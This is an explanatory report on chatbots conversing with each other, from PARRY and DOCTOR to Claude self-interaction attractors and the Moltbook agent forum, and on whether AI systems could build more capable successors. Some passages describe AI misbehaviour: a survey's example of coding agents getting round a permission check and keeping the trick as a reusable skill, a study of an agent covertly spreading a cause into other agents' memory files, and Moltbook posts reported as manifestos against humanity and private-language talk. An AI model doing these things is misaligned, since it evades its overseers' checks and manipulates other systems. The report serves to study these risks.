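# Chatbots talking to each other, and AI systems that could build more capable successors

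## Three ways one AI system can affect another

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. The word is short for "chatterbot", which comes from Michael Mauldin's *CHATTERBOTS, TINYMUDS, and the Turing Test* (1994), a paper about entering such a program in a contest where judges tried to tell programs from people. People have connected chatbots to one another since 1972 to see what they would produce.

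Even before they studied conversations between chatbots, researchers asked whether an AI system could design or train a system better than itself, and whether that system could then do the same. A transcript of two chatbots agreeing about their own bright future is usually not an early stage of this process, though it can look like one because both involve one machine passing something to another. Whether it is one depends on what happens to the text afterwards, and understanding why requires a rough idea of how a chatbot produces a reply.

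### How a chatbot produces a reply

The oldest method uses a script. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, which IEEE Spectrum calls the first chatbot, between 1964 and 1966. *ELIZA* (1966) describes how the program scans the user's sentence from left to right for keywords. Each keyword has templates that split the sentence into pieces and rules that fit some of those pieces into a stock reply. For example, a template that looks for "you" and, later on, "me" splits "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". Its rule discards the opening and inserts "hate" into a stock reply to produce "What makes you think I hate you". The same rule works with any other words between "you" and "me". When a sentence contains no keyword, ELIZA prints an empty remark or brings back a reply built from something the user typed earlier.

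The templates and frames are in a separate file, the script, which Weizenbaum could replace with a Welsh or German one without changing the program. A person can improve ELIZA by editing the script, but talking to ELIZA doesn't change it. This allowed a team that restored the original code decades later to check it against the conversation Weizenbaum had published. With the 1966 script loaded, the program matched that conversation in all but two places, according to *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025).

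Cleverbot, which Rollo Carpenter put online in 1996 under an earlier name, changes when people talk to it, unlike ELIZA, because it stores what they type and reuses it in replies. *Cleverbot Data for Machine Learning* (2016), by Existor, the company behind the program, explains the process starting with an empty database. A user types "hello", and the program stores the line as a way to open a conversation and answers "hello", since it has no other line. The user then types "how are you?", which the program stores as something people say after "hello". To find a reply, Cleverbot compares the whole conversation so far with the stored ones and retrieves a line that somebody once typed at a similar point. Carpenter called it "a conversational Wikipedia" in Live Science's *How the Cleverbot Computer Chats Like a Human*. After twenty years, Existor had about 1.4 billion stored exchanges, and Cleverbot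 used 279 million of them to find its replies.

Today's chatbots write their replies with a language model, a neural network that predicts text. Given the words "what is your", to borrow Existor's example, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word, such as "name", "age" or "favourite". The software picks one of the likelier words, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, until the reply is complete. If $c$ is the conversation so far and $w_1, \dots, w_n$ are the words of a reply, the probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities at each step:

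$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid c, w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

Existor trained a small model of this sort on Cleverbot's logs. The model was a recurrent neural network, but when a user told it that it was an "rnn", its top-scoring reply was "no i'm not" (−2.13), ahead of "my name is cleverbot" (−3.14). If those scores are natural logarithms, as is usual, the probabilities are about 12% and 4%. The model assembled both replies word by word, whereas the older Cleverbot would have looked one up.

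The numbers that determine these probabilities are called the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a weight as the strength of a connection between two of the network's artificial neurons. During training, an algorithm sets the weights by feeding the network examples and, when a prediction is wrong, adjusting the connections to make the right one more likely. For a leading model, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model on chosen examples, or by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. The computing power used to train and run a model is called compute.

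*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) notes that a model's weights usually stay fixed after release. A user's message does not change them. It is added to the context, which is the text the model takes in when it writes its next reply. The context also includes the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has supplied. A chatbot can use a person's name ten minutes after hearing it because the name is still in the context. A new conversation starts without the name unless the surrounding software saved it and adds it to the new context.

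An agent is a language model with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, searching the web or posting messages. It works over many steps towards a goal that a user has set.

### Talking, learning and building

In bare conversation, two programs exchange text, but neither changes the other permanently. Each message enters the context and shapes the next reply, and this influence ends when the conversation does.

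A conversation between chatbots changes later behaviour when someone keeps the text and uses it. A developer may train a model on it, or the software may save part of it to a memory file that the program reads in later sessions. In either case, it is fair to call the change learning.

One system may also build another by doing the engineering that produces it. The first system writes the training code, picks the data, runs the trials and compares the results. The two systems need not communicate, and the new one typically does not exist yet during most of the work.

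*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the safety of self-improving systems, draws a similar distinction between improvement that vanishes at the end of an episode, adaptation that carries over into later sessions, and changes to the procedures that generate and select future improvements. In a hypothetical example from the survey, two coding agents find the same trick for getting round a permission check. One uses the trick and retains nothing. The other saves it as a reusable skill, gets a high score for the task and uses the skill again in later work. A model that developers train on that work may also pick up the trick. The second agent kept the trick without any change to its weights, so learning, as this report uses the word, includes stored notes and skills as well as training.

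If two chatbots, both language models with no saved memory, are left talking to each other overnight, the transcript may run to thousands of messages by morning. It may contain running jokes and a private vocabulary, and the last replies may look nothing like the first. All of this is lost when the programs are restarted. The exchange is bare conversation because whatever seemed to develop did so in the context, and the weights did not change.

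If the two chatbots were instead copies of Cleverbot, and the program saved every line it received, they would learn from the same night of conversation, since each copy could draw on the new lines the next day. Existor saw the problem and set rules on its servers to stop the program from learning from other bots or from itself. A reader therefore cannot tell from a transcript alone whether the chatbots learned from a conversation, and also needs to know what the software did with the text.

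Suppose next that a developer trains a new chatbot on the log of that night. The chatbot learns to produce text like the log, but nothing in the procedure makes it better. For example, if the two chatbots spent the night trading compliments, the new one will learn to do that too.

Existor's experiments came close to this. For most of its tests, the company trained on both sides of each conversation, rather than only on what human users typed, because that doubled the data. The old chatbot's lines, themselves recycled from earlier human users, therefore helped to set the numbers in a new one. Developers now do this deliberately by training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", which they call distillation. The *International AI Safety Report* says some researchers needed as few as 1,000 examples. It also notes that distillation cannot directly advance the best models, because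 it needs a teacher that already exists. A weak chatbot can gain a great deal from a strong one's text, but it is much less obvious how the strongest would gain from its own.

Finally, one AI system can build another. An agent asked to write training code for a new model drafts a program, runs it, uses the error messages to correct mistakes, and produces a new file of weights. The new model need not have been trained on any of the agent's text, and the agent's own weights do not change. This counts as building even if the new model is small and performs poorly. But if a person chose the data, network size, goal and compute budget, that person did most of the design.

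The line between learning and building is not perfectly sharp, especially for training data. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe one form of recursive improvement in which AI systems create or select better training data for the next generation of models. They think it plausible that this is already happening. That classification seems right. An agent that writes ten thousand exercises for a future model, marks the answers and discards the faulty ones is doing engineering, unlike two chatbots whose conversation log happens to be available for training.

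### Successors and recursive self-improvement

A successor is a new AI system that an earlier AI system designed or trained, wholly or in part. The model produced by the agent's code is one example. The chatbot that learned from the overnight log doesn't count, because people designed and trained it and the earlier chatbots only supplied text. A successor doesn't have to be better than the earlier system.

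Recursive self-improvement is a repeating process in which each AI system builds a more capable successor, so each successor must be able to build another. If an AI system builds a superb chess player that cannot write training code, the process stops there. For this reason, several authors define the process by the ability to improve and treat performance on ordinary tasks as secondary. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces that definition to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) likewise distinguishes producing stronger successors from improving the machinery that produces them.

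Sources differ on how much people can contribute to a process that still counts as recursive self-improvement. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, applies the term only to a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the term more loosely. It includes processes that combine AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computers, provided that the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for the next, and it keeps the label "autonomous" for versions with little human direction. The looser usage fits automation that arrives piece by piece, but it can make almost any use of AI in an AI company sound like recursive self-improvement, so anyone who adopts it has to say which parts of the work the machines did and which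 the people did.

Recursive self-improvement is different from a program editing itself. The forum post *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* contrasts "GPT-5 training GPT-6", where one model trains another from scratch, with a model that changes its own architecture and somehow keeps all its memories and goals. Its writer suspects that neural networks may be incapable of changing themselves in this way. Recursive self-improvement does not require self-editing, since a chain of separate successors is enough. Self-editing alone also does not establish that a system is recursive. Gong and colleagues cite a coding agent that revised its own orchestration code, the software that directs the model's steps, with a reported improvement in benchmark scores. They argue that whether such a system counts as recursive depends on how the edits affect its later rounds of editing.

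A more common source of confusion is a person using AI to write code. When an engineer asks a chatbot for a function and pastes it into a training program, the chatbot helps the next model arrive a little sooner, but the engineer still decides what to build and whether it worked. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns against treating such help as evidence of a sustained and largely autonomous process. One commenter on the forum post prefers to see a continuum, with a coding agent that writes most of its own updates as an early and incomplete case. The two views are compatible, because even if there is a continuum, the position of today's systems on it still has to be measured.

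An AI system can also copy its weights to a second computer, which produces a system exactly as capable as the original. A thousand copies may get far more done than one, and Genewein and colleagues treat large collectives of agents as a separate possible route to superhuman ability that could run alongside recursive improvement. But no copy is better at AI research than the original, so copying alone does not give the next generation a more capable builder.

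One system needs more than conversation to produce a more capable one. Gong and colleagues divide a round of improvement into three steps: generating candidate changes, evaluating them and selecting among them, and committing the chosen change so that the next round starts from it. Two chatbots talking overnight can generate many candidates, and might even come up with a good idea for training a network. But by morning nobody would have tested the idea, and the programs would start again without it.

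## Two programs talking while neither learns

### PARRY and DOCTOR

On 18 September 1972, a program called PARRY exchanged typed messages with DOCTOR, a version of ELIZA that imitated a psychotherapist. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby had designed PARRY at Stanford to talk like a patient with paranoia. PARRY ran at Stanford's AI laboratory and DOCTOR at the research company BBN, and a session at UCLA connected to both over the ARPANET, the network that grew into the internet. *PARRY Encounters the DOCTOR* (Cerf, 1973) contains the transcript. It appeared four months later as RFC 439, one of the numbered memos that the network's engineers circulated. The two programs also featured in the network's first large public demonstration, at a conference in Washington in October 1972. Cerf's transcript comes from the September session, though popular accounts often merge the two occasions.

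Shrager (2026), in *PARRY Parries Again*, identifies the DOCTOR in that session as a descendant of a version that Bernie Cosell wrote in the programming language Lisp, rather than Weizenbaum's own program. It worked on the same principle as Weizenbaum's. One of its rules apparently took whatever followed the word "you", changed "my" to "your", and put "Oh? I" in front. When PARRY printed "It's about time you showed some interest in my feelings", the rule produced a good reply, "Oh? I showed some interest in your feelings?" When PARRY printed "I've already told you enough about that", the same rule produced the ungrammatical "Oh? I enough about that?"

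DOCTOR seems to have had five stock replies to lines without a keyword: "I am not sure I understand you fully", "Please go on", "What does that suggest to you?", "What else would you like to discuss?" and "Why do you say that just now?" It cycled through them in that order throughout the transcript, with a single skip, and used them to answer 27 of PARRY's 63 lines. Occasionally it used a stored phrase instead. Three lines after PARRY mentioned that people got on its nerves, DOCTOR asked "Would you like to discuss your nerves?"

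PARRY had a more complex internal state. Colby gave it a story to tell, in which a bookmaker failed to pay a bet, the patient beat him up, and the bookmaker's underworld friends might now want revenge. He also gave it three numbers for fear, anger and mistrust. Input that the program classed as threatening or insulting raised the numbers, calmer input let them fall, and their current values helped determine whether the next line would be cooperative, evasive or hostile. The start-up menu, which Shrager reproduces, lets the operator choose a weak, mild or strong version and print the emotion variables as they change. These numbers worked roughly like a language model's context, carrying the effect of earlier messages through the conversation without changing the program's rules.

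The line "I went to the races" appears six times because of how the two programs responded to each other. PARRY first mentioned a visit to the Bay Meadows track. DOCTOR had no keyword for this and printed "What does that suggest to you?", which gave PARRY no topic to match, so PARRY went back to its story with "I went to the races." DOCTOR had no keyword for that line either, and printed the next stock remark. All six times, the line followed a reply with nothing in it about horses, gambling or crime, and DOCTOR answered it with one of the five stock remarks. The repetition came from two programs that had run out of material and gave each other nothing to match, rather than from persistence, although Cerf, whose comments run through the transcript, called PARRY the "most persistent and patient paranoid I have ever encountered".

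PARRY also printed four complaints about repetition, such as "You harp on the same questions too much." The complaints were accurate, but DOCTOR could only use them to fill in another template. The session ended when PARRY printed "Goodbye" and DOCTOR replied with a request for $399.29.

In April 2026, Lars Brinkhoff got PARRY running again from a 1974 copy of the Stanford system. Rupert Lane then had it converse with Weizenbaum's original ELIZA by copying each line from one program to the other by hand. Shrager calls the result a "quasi-replication" because the 1972 session used a different ELIZA.

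### Lines written by hand and lines borrowed from people

Discover magazine repeated the experiment with two programs from the web era, ALICE and Jabberwacky. It started each exchange by passing a question from one program to the other, then let them continue on their own. Thompson's *I Chat, Therefore I Am* explains how they found their replies. ALICE searched a database of thousands of conversational gambits, written by its creator, Richard Wallace, for one that fitted the phrase it had received or the keywords in it. Jabberwacky, Rollo Carpenter's forerunner of Cleverbot, reused things that people had typed to it. Both programs responded only to the last sentence they received.

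The results are funnier than RFC 439 and more coherent from one line to the next, but not over longer stretches. Asked who created it, Jabberwacky answered that its mother had given birth to it. Later it printed that its mom had wanted to name it "natural pure genius" and, one line later, "I don't have a mother. I am a computer." This is what one would expect if the three lines came from different people and the program checked each only against the latest question. At another point Jabberwacky told ALICE to develop its skills, and ALICE answered, "Perhaps you could develop it and add it to my source code." Jabberwacky replied that it was busy and had to leave soon. ALICE's answer was a template with "develop" in it, and neither program could have edited any code, though out of context the line reads like one machine asking another to improve it.

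The best-known conversation of this kind took place at Cornell University in 2011. Hod Lipson, who taught a class on artificial intelligence there, asked doctoral students Igor Labutov and Jason Yosinski for a demonstration. They put two laptops side by side, connected both to Cleverbot, added synthetic voices and computer-generated faces, and typed "Hi" to start. *Chatty robots go viral on YouTube* (Steele, 2011) reports that the video had more than a million views by the end of August. The two characters exchange pleasantries, quarrel when one accuses the other of being a robot, and move on to religion. The male character also says "I am a unicorn," which Steele notes a human had apparently once typed to Cleverbot.

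Viewers read a lot into the video. Some saw sexual tension between the characters. One objected that people do not talk like that, and another replied that it was just like marriage. "The reaction is the real story," Lipson said, and judging by the transcript, he was right. Both characters were the same program with the same database. The quarrel, the theology and the flirtation were pieces of human conversation that viewers put back together.

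The claim that neither program learned needs a qualification, because Cleverbot stores the lines it receives. Steele mentions that the Cornell team wondered what would happen if two copies went on talking for a long time. It is not clear that Existor's rules against learning from bots would have excluded lines exchanged between two laptops in Ithaca in 2011. If they did not, a few of those lines may have appeared in other people's chats the following week, but this would not have affected the exchange in the video. The exchange also differs from those between the negotiating bots that Facebook trained in 2017, whose English grew strange because training kept changing their weights.

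### Copies of Claude in conversation

Language models do not need prewritten lines, so two of them can talk for much longer without an obvious breakdown. In the usual test, called self-interaction, a developer runs two copies of one model and passes each copy's output to the other as if a user had written it. The developer does not train either copy during the conversation.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), released with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, describes such a test. Two copies of the model talked to each other after receiving an opening prompt such as "You have complete freedom" and little else. In 90–100% of the conversations, they soon turned to consciousness, self-awareness or the nature of their own existence. They then moved to lavish mutual thanks and spiritual or poetic language. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit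 words, emoji messages, or nearly blank messages that stood for silence. Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and wrote that it had emerged without intentional training. An attractor is a pattern that conversations settle into from many different starting points.

Across 200 of these conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared in every one, about 96 times on average. "Eternal" and "dance" appeared in at least 99% of them. Some of the averages can mislead, however. The spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per conversation, or about 3,000 in all, but 2,725 of those were in a single conversation.

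Two other results from the same card are less often repeated. When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but typically had not reached the spiritual stage. So the bliss depended partly on a set-up that required them to keep replying. The same pattern also appeared in automated safety tests, where the model had a task or a role to perform and the other party sometimes tried to provoke harmful behaviour. About 13% of those interactions reached the same state within 50 turns.

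Anthropic ran a larger comparison for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, published in April of that year. It covered several generations of Claude, with 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model and various phrasings of the instruction "You may act freely in this open-ended context". The topics had shifted. Consciousness was the main subject in 72% of the conversations between copies of Claude Sonnet 4, but in fewer than 5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 talked mostly about the conversation itself (50%), copies of Opus 4.6 about whether they were putting on a performance (46%), and copies of Mythos Preview about uncertainty, in particular over their own experience (50%). The endings changed as well:

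| Model | How conversations ended | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss: affirmations in capitals, infinity symbols, festive emoji | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

Bliss endings disappeared starting with the 4.5 generation. The number of emoji per conversation ranged from 1,306 for Opus 4.1 to 0.2 for Opus 4.5, with 37 for Mythos Preview.

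A conversation between two copies of Mythos Preview illustrates the circular ending. The copies discuss whether their uncertainty is genuine or rehearsed, and write a sonnet about it together. Then they try to stop. One promises to treat the next symbol as the last word and not to answer it. The other thanks it for the gift and says it will let that be the last word, but the next message is a turtle. The software required 30 turns, so every farewell arrived as a message that needed a reply. The models were describing this situation correctly, and their failure to stop need not be a sign of anything like politeness or loneliness.

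Anthropic also observed that the conversations lacked direction. Some pairs of models began by inventing a small task or question to pursue together, but they drifted away from it within a few turns.

The two cards' figures for Claude Opus 4 look inconsistent. In the 2025 card, 90–100% of its conversations explored consciousness and related matters. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an online guide to the Mythos Preview card, reads the 2026 chart as showing consciousness as the main topic in only about 35%. Neither card explains the gap, but the first counts every conversation in which the subject came up, while the second assigns each conversation one main topic. A conversation that opens with consciousness and spends most of its length on poetry or gratitude would count under the first measure but not necessarily under the second. The opening instructions also differed, which may have contributed.

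People also sometimes mistakenly cite the 2025 figure as the share of conversations that ended in bliss. The card gives no percentage for that, only "most". The 32% in the table is for Opus 4.1, a later model, so it can't be used as the missing percentage.

It is hard to say whether the pattern has changed again. Anthropic's *System Cards* for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026), Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), and Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) all list sections on model welfare in their contents, but none lists a section on self-interaction. Anthropic may still be running the test.

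### Debates between different models

These results all concern one company's models, each talking to itself. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) compared models from several developers and also paired different models with each other. It used mostly small, inexpensive models, including GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1, Qwen 3.5 and Nemotron 3 Nano. The conversations were 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, from the death penalty to school uniforms, with one side instructed to support a proposal and the other to oppose it.

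To compare the final replies in the debates, Ko and Geiping converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers, using a standard technique that places texts of similar meaning close together. They subtracted the average for each topic, so that what remained reflected how a model talked more than what it talked about. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies started close to those of the other models and moved, turn by turn, towards a region of its own.

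How separate these regions are is a harder question. The paper's main measure is a basin separation score. It takes the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of its nearest rival, and divides by the spread of the model's own final replies. If $a_i$ are the model's final replies, $\mu$ is their average and $b_j$ are the rival's final replies, then

$$S_{\text{basin}} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{i,j}\lVert a_i-b_j\rVert^2}{\operatorname{mean}_i\lVert a_i-\mu\rVert^2}$$

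The scores run from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping treat any value above 1 as a sign that the regions are separate, and every model passes. But no model could have failed. Because the deviations $a_i-\mu$ average to zero, the numerator splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{mean}_{i,j}\lVert a_i-b_j\rVert^2 = \operatorname{mean}_i\lVert a_i-\mu\rVert^2 + \operatorname{mean}_j\lVert b_j-\mu\rVert^2$$

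Dividing by the model's own spread makes the first part exactly 1, so only the second part is informative. The paper's appendix reports it separately: 3.08 for Gemini Flash, 1.39 for Qwen, 1.31 for Claude Haiku and 1.05 for GPT-4o mini. It is below 1 for the other four models in the comparison, down to 0.50 for Nemotron, which means the nearest rival's final replies lie closer, on average, to the centre of Nemotron's region than Nemotron's own replies do. On this measure, the evidence for a distinct region is decent for about half the models and weak for the rest. Two checks give the general idea more support. The models still drifted apart when Ko and Geiping removed the supporter and opposer roles, and a selection of debates repeated with different random seeds finished in similar places.

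The mixed pairs are the most interesting part. For each model, Ko and Geiping took the final reply it gives when debating itself, $s_A$, the final reply its partner gives when debating itself, $s_B$, and the final reply it actually gave in the mixed debate, $m$. They then calculated how far along the line from $s_A$ to $s_B$ the model had moved:

$$\alpha = \frac{(m-s_A)\cdot(s_B-s_A)}{\lVert s_B-s_A\rVert^2}$$

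A value of 0 means the partner did not move the model, and 1 means the model ended where its partner usually does. GPT-4.1 nano moved furthest, averaging 0.665, followed by Nemotron (0.588) and Gemini Flash (0.540). Claude Haiku moved least, at 0.266, and it moved each of its partners more than they moved it, though only barely in Qwen's case. On average, two models finished about 24% closer together than when each debated itself. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano finished 68% closer, while Grok and Gemini Flash finished very slightly further apart.

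Every model also moved sideways, off the line between the two usual endings, and it moved further sideways than towards its partner. Some of this sideways movement is probably ordinary variation between debates, but "pull" still describes only part of what happens when two models talk.

To find out what the pull consisted of, Ko and Geiping had another language model score each message for traits such as agreement and flattery. Claude Haiku scored highest for commenting on the conversation itself, at 0.331 against 0.116 for the next model, and its partners began making more of these comments. Anthropic's test gave the same model, Haiku 4.5, quite different instructions, and half of its free conversations were still mainly about the conversation itself. The two research groups used different methods, so their shared finding is better evidence of a stable, model-specific tendency than any of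 the distance scores. Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen mostly passed flattery on to their partners.

### Why conversations settle

The most popular explanation is amplification. Each copy responds in a slightly stronger version of its partner's tone, so a small initial tendency becomes extreme over many turns. Ko and Geiping trace this explanation of the Claude results to the writer Scott Alexander.

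A toy rule makes the idea easier to examine. The numbers here are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured them in a real model. Let $x$ be the warmth of a message, and let the next message have warmth

$$x_{\text{next}} = a\,x + b$$

where $a$ is the share of the partner's warmth that carries over into the reply and $b$ is the warmth that the model adds by itself. Take $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$, and start from a neutral greeting with $x = 0$. The next messages have warmth 0.1, 0.19 and 0.271, and the thirtieth reply reaches 0.96. The level keeps approaching 1 and never passes it. If the conversation starts at 2 instead, it cools towards 1 from above. A warmth of 1 is therefore an attractor. It is the value at which a message produces another message exactly like it, and solving $x = ax + b$ gives it as

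$$x^* = \frac{b}{1-a}$$

With $a = 0.9$, the final level is ten times $b$, so a lean too small to notice in a single reply can dominate a long conversation. Doubling the lean doubles the final level.

When $a$ is greater than 1, warmth grows without limit. With $a = 1.1$ and the same $b$, it is 1.6 after ten replies, 5.7 after twenty and 16.4 after thirty. Real messages can only become so warm, so a conversation like this would eventually reach a maximum, perhaps with messages containing capital letters and 2,725 spirals.

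The rule also works for quantities that shrink. Suppose $x$ is the length of a message, each reply is 80% as long as the last, and $b$ is zero. A 300-word message then leads to a reply of three or four words after twenty turns. The single-emoji endings of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 could arise this way, without either copy being especially enthusiastic.

Models can have different values of $a$ and $b$, which roughly illustrates why one partner influences the other more. Suppose one model largely ignores its partner's tone ($a = 0.3$, $b = 0.7$) and settles at 1 when it talks to itself. Another follows its partner closely ($a = 0.9$, $b = 0.3$) and settles at 3. When they talk to each other, the first ends at about 1.08 and the second at about 1.27, so nearly all the change is in the model that copies more. A similar difference may explain the contrast between Claude Haiku and GPT-4.1 nano, although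 Ko and Geiping's measurements do not test this directly.

In one of their results, two copies of a model discussed a topic without assigned sides, and the copies' opinions levelled off at a value typical of that model instead of becoming steadily more extreme. The case with $a$ below 1 therefore looks like the better description, at least for opinions. These debates don't support the idea, which the word "amplification" can suggest, that any bias will keep growing if two chatbots talk for long enough.

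The toy rule can explain why a conversation settles, but not why it settles on cosmic unity rather than, say, football. Two other explanations address the choice of topic. One is training for a warm persona. Anthropic trains Claude to be helpful and harmless and to have selected character traits. In these conversations, a model with a strong habit of being curious and appreciative talks only to a copy with the same habit. The other explanation is the training text. Human writing contains plenty of stories and essays about machines waking up, and plenty of spiritual writing in which talk about consciousness leads to unity and silence, so a model that predicts text may continue in the same way. Ko and Geiping cite an essay by the blogger nostalgebraist that combines the two explanations. On that view, developers never fully specified the "assistant" character, and the model fills in the gaps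 from both kinds of training.

Persona and training text are possible sources of $b$, while amplification concerns what happens to it afterwards, so these explanations are more compatible than they seem. The refinement stage looks like the main source of the differences between Claude models, which ended their conversations in very different ways despite being released within about a year of each other. The stock of human writing is unlikely to have changed enough in that time to remove bliss altogether, whereas Anthropic can change how it refines a model with every release. The vocabulary of the bliss may still have come from books. The simplest form of the amplification account does not easily explain the 13% of safety tests that ended in the same state, because an auditor trying to provoke bad behaviour would not respond to warmth with greater warmth.

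Two experiments could help separate these accounts. In the first, a researcher could pair Claude Opus 4 with a partner whose messages keep a fixed, neutral tone. If the model still drifted towards the spiritual, mutual amplification could not be the main cause. If it did not, that account would gain considerable support. To test the persona account, a researcher could pair a model with a copy of itself before refinement, then do the same with the refined version and compare the conversations.

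### What the transcripts can show about inner experience

When two copies of Opus 4 thank each other for a meeting of minds, some readers will wonder whether the programs experience anything. Readers cannot tell from the transcripts. A language model learns to write from an enormous amount of human text, much of it by people describing what they feel, so it could write fluent first-person accounts of experience whether or not it had any. Jabberwacky, an older program, said that it dreamed and remembered its dreams vividly because a person had typed something similar.

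Claude's own statements on the subject are too unstable to help much. Before the release of Opus 4, Anthropic had an outside organisation, Eleos AI Research, interview the model. Eleos found that small changes in the prompt could lead the model to say "I am a person" or to describe itself as one of many "sophisticated pattern-matching systems, not conscious beings". By default it said it was uncertain. When Anthropic showed Opus 4 the transcripts of its conversations with itself, the model expressed wonder and judged that, if it had experiences, these would be joyful. But this judgement is also text from the same model, and a model trained towards warmth would be expected to write it.

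The disappearance of the bliss pattern also doesn't show that there was no experience behind it. If training can change what a model says about its experience, the cheerful reports of one version and the doubtful reports of the next are both unreliable. Anthropic calls the connection between a model's emotional expressions and any subjective experience unclear but possible, and collects the data in case it turns out to matter.

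The transcripts are much more informative about behaviour. They show that models have habits a single reply would not reveal, that these habits differ between models and versions, and that some models pass theirs on to their conversation partners. Anthropic leaves open whether to call such habits personalities or trained stylistic tendencies. In all of these tests, a model kept the habits it picked up from its partner only as long as the context lasted. Agents that save what they read and meet again the next day may keep them longer.

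## Groups of agents that remember and copy one another

When agents share saved notes, what one of them finds out can change what another does later. Suppose agent A discovers that a booking website rejects dates with the day before the month, and records this in a file that its whole team can open. The next morning, the software that runs agent B loads the file into B's context along with B's own task, and B puts the month first. B's weights are unchanged, but its replies now depend on A's note $m$ as well as on the rest of its context $c$:

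$$P(\text{reply} \mid c) \quad\text{becomes}\quad P(\text{reply} \mid c, m)$$

If agent B adds a line of its own, agent C will read both. Something can pass down this chain only if an agent writes it down, the software later loads it, and the model acts on it.

How much the file helps depends heavily on what it contains. In *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026), new agents received parts of the memory of an earlier agent that had explored a simulated world and found ore. Agents whose part recorded the ore's location dug straight to it and almost always succeeded, while those whose part ended before the discovery did no better than agents with no memory.

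*Generative Agents* (Park et al., 2023), an early system of this kind, simulated a town of 25 characters and gave each one a log of everything it had perceived and done. When a character had to act, the software retrieved entries that were recent, important or relevant and added them to the language model's context. Whenever the importance scores of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the model also wrote "reflections", general conclusions drawn from the log. These were added to the log, and later reflections could build on them. A character's opinion of a neighbour could therefore keep affecting its behaviour long after the software had stopped retrieving the conversation that formed it.

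In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could deliberately spread an idea this way. Six agents shared a coding project, and one had instructions to promote a cause and could only send direct messages. The others had a last chance to update their memory files before the session ended, and the researchers counted an agent as converted only if its file clearly argued for the cause. Harmless causes such as whale conservation spread more easily than harmful ones, and a brief warning in the agents' instructions stopped nearly all of the spread. The researchers call the risk "real but currently limited".

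### Moltbook

On 28 January 2026, Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum where only AI agents were supposed to post. Its agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal AI agents. Each agent had a file describing its personality and another, supplied by Moltbook, that explained how to post and suggested topics. A timer called the "heartbeat" woke the agent at intervals of four hours or more. The agent then read the latest posts, decided whether to write something and went dormant again, so each post could enter the context of thousands of other agents.

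*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered on Moltbook within three days. They debated their own consciousness, founded a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism, wrote manifestos against humanity and appeared to be inventing a private language. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said they were "self-organizing" and discussing how to speak privately.

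Security researchers soon found that people could have written any of the posts on Moltbook. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how the security company gained access to the site's whole database within minutes, using a key left in the code of its web pages. The site advertised 1.5 million agents, but the database listed only about 17,000 human owners. The site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script, and anyone could edit existing posts and so change what other people's agents read. Moltbook closed these holes within hours of Wiz's warning. The reported ratio of 88 agents per owner is unreliable. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune (2026) that he had used an agent to register a million accounts himself. If the site's later total of 1.6 million included them, the other owners averaged about 35 agents each.

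Li tried to separate the agents' own posts from those that people had prompted. An agent on a timer should post at regular intervals, so Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by their mean:

$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{gap}}}{\mu_{\text{gap}}}$$

Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a score of 0.18, while gaps of half an hour, half an hour, one hour and 14 hours give 1.44. Li took scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and 54.8% scored above 1.

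These percentages are less precise than they look. An agent that wakes on schedule but posts only with probability $p$ each time has a long-run CoV of $\sqrt{1-p}$. If it posts on half of its wakings, its CoV is 0.71, which puts it in the ambiguous middle group even with no human involved, so 15.3% is probably too low. The formula never exceeds 1, which supports the upper threshold, but interruptions can push an agent's score past that threshold. Twenty gaps of four hours and one of 44 hours give a CoV of about 1.4, and Moltbook was offline for about 44 hours at the start of February. Li uses the restart to check the method but describes it inconsistently, saying both that human-run accounts came back first because every agent needed a new login and that automatic agents came back first because they needed no attention.

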